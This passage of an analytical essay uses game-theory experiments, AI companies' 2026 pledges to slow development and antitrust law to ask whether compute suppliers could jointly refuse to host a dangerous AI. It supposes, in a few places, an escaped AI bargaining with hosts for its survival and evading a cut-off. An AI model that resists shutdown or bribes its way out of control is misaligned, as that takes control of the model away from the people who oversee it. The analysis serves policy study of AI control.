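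In LSE Business Review, Mengel gives the example of the game show Golden Balls, in which two contestants each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If one steals, a contestant who chose to split gets nothing, but would have got nothing by stealing too, so splitting carries no risk. Contestants cooperate surprisingly often, even though the temptation to steal is large. Mengel concludes that policymakers would probably achieve more by reducing the risk of cooperating than by reducing the temptation to defect. For suppliers, that might mean compensating any host that refused alone.

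Gächter and colleagues dispute the finding behind this advice. They reanalysed Mengel's data on one-shot games, keeping only the 36 of 73 games in which joint cooperation earns the pair the most money in total. The effect of risk shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In their own second study, raising the temptation index from 0.17 to 0.38 cut cooperation by about 8 percentage points among students and 11 among online workers, while risk made no detectable difference.

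The hosting companies' dilemma is the kind of game they kept, since the companies' payoffs total 0 if both refuse and −2 if only one does. Their result is therefore the better guide here, and it favours fines for serving over compensation for refusing. In an assurance game, however, there is no greed to reduce, and compensating a lone refuser addresses the actual obstacle, which is the fear of refusing alone.

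### Meeting the same partner again

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Most participants played several repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a row, each with a fixed probability of continuing after every round. As in Skyrms's example, a high enough chance of another round turns the repeated game into an assurance game, in which cooperation is an equilibrium. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

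| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The type of game therefore affects experienced players much more than beginners, and so does the chance of meeting again. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, but from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Suppliers would be beginners when they faced their first seriously dangerous AI, so the prospect of a long business relationship might influence them less than the theory suggests.

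Cooperation also varied widely between assurance games, which the averages don't show. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not the risk-dominant one, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation is not risk-dominant in the hosting companies' assurance game either, since each company had to be two-thirds confident that the other would cooperate. Cooperation was also very low in a game where a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what the two could gain by cooperating. How confident players need to be in each other seems to predict their behaviour better than whether the game is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, though many people defected even in some games where cooperation was risk-dominant.

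### Failure without temptation

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment on assurance games with many players. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes its design. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

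If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Students had no temptation to cheat, because a student who dropped to 1 while the others stayed at 7 would get $0.70 instead of $1.30. The only reason to choose a low number was fear that somebody else would.

That fear was enough to drive effort down. The students' first choices varied widely, but after each round they learned their group's lowest effort, and within ten rounds 72% of them chose 1. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the lowest choice in all seven groups was 1 in every round after the third. When students instead played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome.

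Weber combines these results with later experiments on similar games. The table shows the position in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one person chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The worked model of five suppliers helps explain the pattern. If the students could choose only 1 or 7, choosing 7 would be the better bet when there was more than a 50% chance that all the others would choose 7. A student in a pair would need to be more than 50% confident that their partner would choose 7, while a student in a group of 16 would need to be about 95% confident in each of the other 15, assuming they decide independently.

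The groups of ten in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment did far better when they knew the threshold, but members could announce pledges, and those who gave more could make up for those who gave less. If an AI needs only one host, suppliers that refuse to serve it can't make up for one that continues.

Van Huyck and colleagues also tried removing the cost of effort, so that a student lost nothing by choosing 7 when others chose lower numbers. 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. But when the cost returned, 84% of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds. If suppliers behaved similarly, a scheme that covered their losses from refusing might work well while it lasted, but they might stop cooperating once it ended.

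### Talking first and starting small

In 1992, the economist Russell Cooper and three colleagues tested whether communication helps pairs cooperate in an assurance game. A safe choice earned a player 800 points whatever the other player did. A cooperative choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better choice only for a player who was more than 80% confident that the other would cooperate. Without communication, nearly all the pairs played safe. About half the pairs cooperated when one player could send a non-binding message about what they intended to do, and about nine in ten did when both players could.

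Two or three suppliers that would rather refuse together might therefore need only to exchange announcements. That may not be enough for twenty, since Weber notes that communication helps small groups but that large ones find coordination difficult even when they can talk.

Weber's own experiment tested another remedy, which was to start with a pair and add people gradually. Groups of 12 students played the effort game with slightly lower payments. In five groups, all 12 played from the start, and all five groups ended with a lowest effort of 1. In other groups, two students began and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone knew. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups kept their lowest effort above 1 as they grew to 12, and some stayed at 7. Every group fell to 1 if its newcomers hadn't seen those results.

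Suppliers couldn't copy this method during a crisis. Weber's first two students earned the full reward for cooperating before anyone else joined, whereas two hosts that refuse an AI gain nothing while a third is willing to run all of it. Suppliers could practise beforehand on easier cases, such as refusing known criminal customers, and let new members see who had kept their word. The record would have to be public, or at least open to every supplier meant to rely on it.

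### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the AI case, but it studies racing rather than joint refusal. Participants recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Unsafe development also moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1.

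The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had always played unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had played unsafe less often.

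Each round on its own is a Deadlock, but the risk can make the whole race a different game. The next table compares only two plans, always playing safe and always playing unsafe. The required confidence follows from the researchers' payoff formulas.

| Maximum risk | Game over the whole race | Confidence needed to play safe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deadlock | Safe play never pays | 64% |
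| 60% | Assurance game | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | Assurance game | 3% | 56% |

If participants had followed these incentives, there should have been far more safe play in the version with a 90% risk than in the one with a 60% risk. The researchers predicted a difference before collecting the data but found none. Participants may have struggled to work out the long-run payoffs, and they weren't limited to two plans. When the researchers also allowed for players who copy their opponent's last move, the game with a 60% risk had only unsafe equilibria. But even the change from Deadlock to an assurance game reduced unsafe play by only about 8 percentage points.

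The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. After an opponent played unsafe, the odds that a participant would play unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title mentions, is less certain. After both players had chosen safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings are exploratory, and the researchers warn that they don't establish cause and effect.

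This pattern suggests that news of a competitor still serving the AI could influence a supplier more than a revised estimate of the danger. But the experiment omits a central feature of the problem, which is that a real safety failure can harm everyone. As the researchers acknowledge, the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it. People also took large risks that only they would bear. This is evidence against relying on liability alone to make suppliers careful, but it is mild because they were risking only a few pounds.

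### From students to suppliers

The sums were small in the other experiments too. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, a student could earn about $6 to $35 in a typical two-hour session. Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily change the results, because multiplying every payoff by a million leaves the game and the required confidence the same. But a company might hire analysts, consult lawyers and think for days before risking a billion dollars, and fear of death or bankruptcy may affect people differently from the hope of earning another dollar.

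Gächter and colleagues compared students with online workers. The workers cooperated in 3.9 of the eight games on average and the students in 3.0, but both groups cooperated less when the temptation to defect was higher. This suggests that cooperation rates in a laboratory are a poor forecast of how many suppliers would refuse, but that the finding that higher payments for defecting reduce cooperation is more likely to hold.

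Companies can also telephone one another, sign contracts and ask a government to enforce them, which most of these participants could not do. The complete failure of large silent groups therefore probably overstates how hard cooperation would be for companies. But the students in van Huyck and colleagues' game failed to cooperate even though they knew the payoffs exactly, and suppliers would also have to judge whether the AI was dangerous.

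Role-playing exercises allow for more of this complexity but give researchers less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what facilitators learned from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Players acting as companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.

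These are the facilitators' impressions, not measurements, and the game may encourage players to compete because it sets up a race. They are still a reason not to assume that realistic conversation would solve the problem as easily as messages did for Cooper's pairs, who could send only a simple message about a simple choice and had little to gain by lying.

None of these experiments included anything like a suspect AI bargaining for its survival. The payoffs were fixed in advance, and no outside party could offer more to the last person still considering cooperating. A closer test of joint refusal would give one participant a budget for bribes and let the others see or suspect that somebody was about to accept one.

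## What AI companies' conditional promises to slow down show

In September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies publicly backed slowing the development of AI. This was the closest thing yet to a real test of conditional cooperation among competitors with billions of dollars at stake. But the promises concerned the companies' own research, and no supplier offered to cut off anyone's AI, so the episode is only an analogy for joint refusal.

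### Nine hours in September

On the morning of Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan to slow the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
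3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. The second step depended on the other companies, and parts of it needed the government's help. Starting with evaluators makes sense in an assurance game, because even companies that prefer to hold back together need a way to check on one another.

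Antitrust law was an obstacle to the second step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. Governments would only need to permit these conversations, not take part in them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

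One promise probably didn't produce the others in a single day. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that, three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the established companies, or an election-season trick. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so the administration looked unlikely to help. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement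 on safety* (2026).

Two weeks later the White House produced its own agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, and that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord as signed created no binding rules.

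### What the companies had done by December

| Company | Position in September | Condition | Action by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised access for evaluators | None | Evaluators at work since October |
| Anthropic | Proposed common limits on progress | Other companies join, and governments permit the talks | No common limit announced; some delays of its own |
| OpenAI | Promised the same access for evaluators | None stated | Pilots with four outside groups, with narrower access |
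| Google DeepMind | Supported the plan's direction | Details still to be settled | Google signed the White House accord |
| SpaceXAI | Agreed with Amodei | None stated | Signed the White House accord |

Anthropic gave access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Three weeks later the team published its first findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

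Rivalry therefore limits how far developers can reassure one another, since the evidence that would earn a rival's trust might also help that rival compete. Hosts would have less of this problem because a host can prove that it has closed an account without revealing many trade secrets, though it may struggle to prove that the AI hasn't come back under another name.

OpenAI's programme is smaller than what it had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo would spend four months inside OpenAI, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

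In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, the accord gave it an easier standard to meet. Suppliers negotiating a joint refusal could have the same problem if they replaced a firm agreement between a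 few of them with a vague one that everyone could sign.

### Words and costly acts

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even in an assurance game, an announcement can be worthless as evidence of what a player will do. If hosting company A intends to keep serving the agent, it gets −1 if company B refuses and −3 if B serves. A therefore wants B to refuse whether or not A plans to refuse too, and would announce a refusal either way. Messages worked well in Cooper's experiment, but there a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by misleading the other.

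AI developers are more like the hosts, because each gains when its rivals slow down. A company would have had reason to make the endorsements of 12 September whether or not it meant to slow down.

Delays are better evidence than promises because a company that delays risks losing ground to its competitors. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan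 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These acts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem. Anthropic used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which a company might want to do for its own benefit. The Straits Times also mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that speed, a company that paused for six weeks would need little more than six weeks to reach the point it would have reached with neither the pause nor AI's help.

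Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add only 12 weeks in total.

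OpenAI's clearest sacrifice was to delay going public. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Raising money later has a cost, but a company can have many reasons to delay going public, and investors could not tell how much safety influenced the decision.

Anthropic accepted its delays without making them depend on what anyone else did. The truly conditional part of the plan, a shared limit on progress, had required no sacrifice from anyone by December because its conditions had not been met. So the delays suggest that Anthropic thought a little restraint was worthwhile even if its rivals raced. They don't show whether it would stick to a much larger sacrifice once its rivals had made one too.

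### Policies that depend on rivals

Some companies had written down conditions of this kind well before September. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, publicly announce the change to its safeguards and judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the other developer's.

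Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. The third version, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promised to delay if it was leading in AI development and its executives thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

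Critics see such clauses as excuses prepared in advance. The payoffs can't settle whether they are, because in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, a company stops cooperating when it expects a rival to defect. The clauses therefore show only that the company prefers mutual defection (P) to cooperating alone (S). Its behavior when rivals hold back would be needed to learn whether it prefers mutual cooperation (R) to defecting alone (T).

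Detailed requirements can make a clause harder to abuse. OpenAI must announce the change, which exposes it to criticism, and must stay safer than its rival. If two companies have the same clause, the second requirement prevents them from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the company with weaker safeguards can't cite the other as a reason to weaken them further. A third company with no such policy could still lead both to weaken their safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

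A right to stop cooperating can even help companies start cooperating. Suppose each host in the earlier assurance game can see what the other does, and resumes service a quarter of the way through the contract if the other has kept serving. A host that refuses alone then gets −3.5 instead of −5, and one that serves alone gets −2.5 instead of −1. The probability each host must assign to the other refusing, for refusal to be worthwhile, falls from two-thirds to one-sixth. But a single false report that a host is still serving the AI could lead all the others to resume service.

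In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop, regardless of its rivals, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also argues that by racing in order to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race.

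### Why antitrust law distrusts a joint refusal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, and the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that the company may also announce in advance when it will refuse to deal. If one seller turns a customer away, the customer can normally go to another. A joint refusal removes that option, which is the purpose of the agreement.

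Courts are harshest when powerful companies combine to deny a competitor something it needs. They usually examine the effects of other joint refusals on competition more fully. Several of the largest cloud firms develop AI themselves or own stakes in companies that do, so they could face the harsher treatment if they jointly cut off another developer's model.

Good intentions are an uncertain defence under antitrust law. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. In 1941 it ruled against dress designers who had boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, and said the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying was also unlawful. Suppliers that cut off an AI that was attacking hospitals would have a much better argument than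 either group, but they would have to act before any court had accepted it.

Competitors can lawfully make the same choice if each decides independently. But in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors who had all adopted restrictions that a cinema operator proposed in a letter naming every one of them. It did so partly because each distributor risked losing business by acting alone but stood to gain if all of them acted. Hosts in an assurance game have the same pattern of payoffs, since refusing makes sense for each host only when the others refuse too. A plaintiff can use that to argue that the hosts must have agreed.

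On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers used similar reasoning when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan, they rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are fake.

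The lawsuit's claims are unproven, and the companies could argue that they endorsed a general idea and then made separate decisions. Even so, the lawsuit makes an assurance game harder to solve, because competitors build trust by saying publicly what they will do if the others do it too, and those statements can be used as evidence against them.

Each supplier could reduce the risk by publishing its own trigger for refusing service, such as a finding by an independent laboratory, without mentioning what competitors do. An order from a court or government would protect suppliers better, because they would be obeying the order rather than an agreement. An informal request from the White House might not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval doesn't excuse an unlawful agreement unless Congress has authorised it.

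An American waiver would not apply in Europe either. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors is for sustainability standards.

Some critics distrusted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead can benefit from a rule that slows everyone and keeps them in the same order.

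Sacks's dare is a poor test of whether the companies meant their promises, because a company in an assurance game may sincerely prefer joint restraint and still refuse to slow down alone. But Altman's remark that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption weakens the case for granting one, at least for safety work that a company can do by itself.

### How legal risk changes the game

A lawsuit over a joint refusal mainly costs the companies that took part, so it lowers R and leaves the other payoffs roughly unchanged. In the assurance game between the two hosts, R was 0, T was −1, P was −3 and S was −5.

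| Expected legal cost to each host | Game | Confidence needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assurance game | 67% |
| 0.5 | Assurance game | 80% |
| Between 1 and 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Refusing never pays |
| Above 3 | Deadlock | Refusing never pays |

A legal cost of 0.5 for joint refusal already makes the hosts more hesitant to refuse. Above 1, each host would rather serve the agent alone than join a refusal and bear that cost, even though the agent is just as dangerous as before and neither host has become greedier.

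American law lets private plaintiffs collect three times their loss in antitrust cases. Suppose the agent's operator could prove a loss of 4 and had a 25% chance of winning. If the two hosts split ordinary damages evenly, each would expect to pay 0.5, and they would still be in an assurance game. With triple damages, each would expect to pay 1.5, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. A rich host risks paying more than half, because a plaintiff can collect the whole amount from one defendant, who can't make the others contribute.

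Legal risk matters less when the AI is more dangerous. In the worked model, any one of the five suppliers could run the whole AI for a fee of 30, and a supplier that broke a joint refusal lost 70. The expected legal cost of a joint refusal would have to exceed 70 to create a prisoner's dilemma. A cost of 40 would leave the suppliers in an assurance game, but each would need to be 84% confident, rather than 74%, that each of the others would refuse.

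A legal shield can therefore restore an assurance game, but only where the law was what disrupted it. It wouldn't help with a host that wants the fee enough to serve the suspect AI even if all the others refuse.

### Two readings of the episode

An optimist could say that the companies behaved much as parties in an assurance game should. One of them proposed restraint, offered a means of checking it and asked for permission to talk. Its fiercest competitors agreed within hours, and OpenAI gave evaluators limited access, although no law required it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, in effect saying that Anthropic prefers R to P.

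A pessimist would say that every company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual cooperation (R) to mutual defection (P). The companies had other reasons to sound cautious, since midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. By December, the most specific restraint was a 14-day wait by a company whose chief executive thought 60 to 90 days would be better. OpenAI had given its evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

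The pessimist better explains why the promises had so little effect, but that doesn't prove the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. They never reached joint restraint, so nobody could see whether one of them would have taken advantage of it. A company in an assurance game would also have kept racing if it doubted that its rivals would slow down.

If OpenAI and Google adopted a 60-day wait and let outsiders confirm it, a company that wanted only assurance would lengthen its own 14-day wait. A company that kept its wait at 14 days and used the other 46 to pull ahead would show that it preferred T to R.

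### Slowing one's own work and refusing a customer

Developers can slow down in small steps. Anthropic could delay for six weeks, see how its rivals responded, and then extend or end the delay. This lets competitors build trust gradually, but hosts can't do that if one of them can keep an AI running by itself.

A developer that slows down may also benefit directly, as Anthropic did by improving its security. A host that turns a customer away mainly loses the customer's fees, and the customer may sue it for breach of contract. But losing one customer's fees is usually a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead in the race to build superintelligence, so a company unwilling to give up its lead might still readily turn a customer away.

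Anthropic and a host would also have different evidence. Anthropic could examine its own model before deciding how long to wait, while a host would be judging someone else's AI from outside, perhaps with the AI's operator insisting nothing was wrong.

An agreement to slow down spreads the losses over millions of customers, yet four of them sued within a week. A joint refusal would concentrate the losses on one operator, which would know who had cut it off and could have billions of dollars to recover. Legal risk might therefore deter suppliers more than it deterred the developers.

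Google belongs to both groups because it develops AI and rents out computing power. Hassabis's endorsement didn't commit either business to anything, and it didn't address whether Google would cut off a paying customer whose AI had escaped. Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, but the accord's reported commitments covered controls and audits and included no promise to withhold chips.
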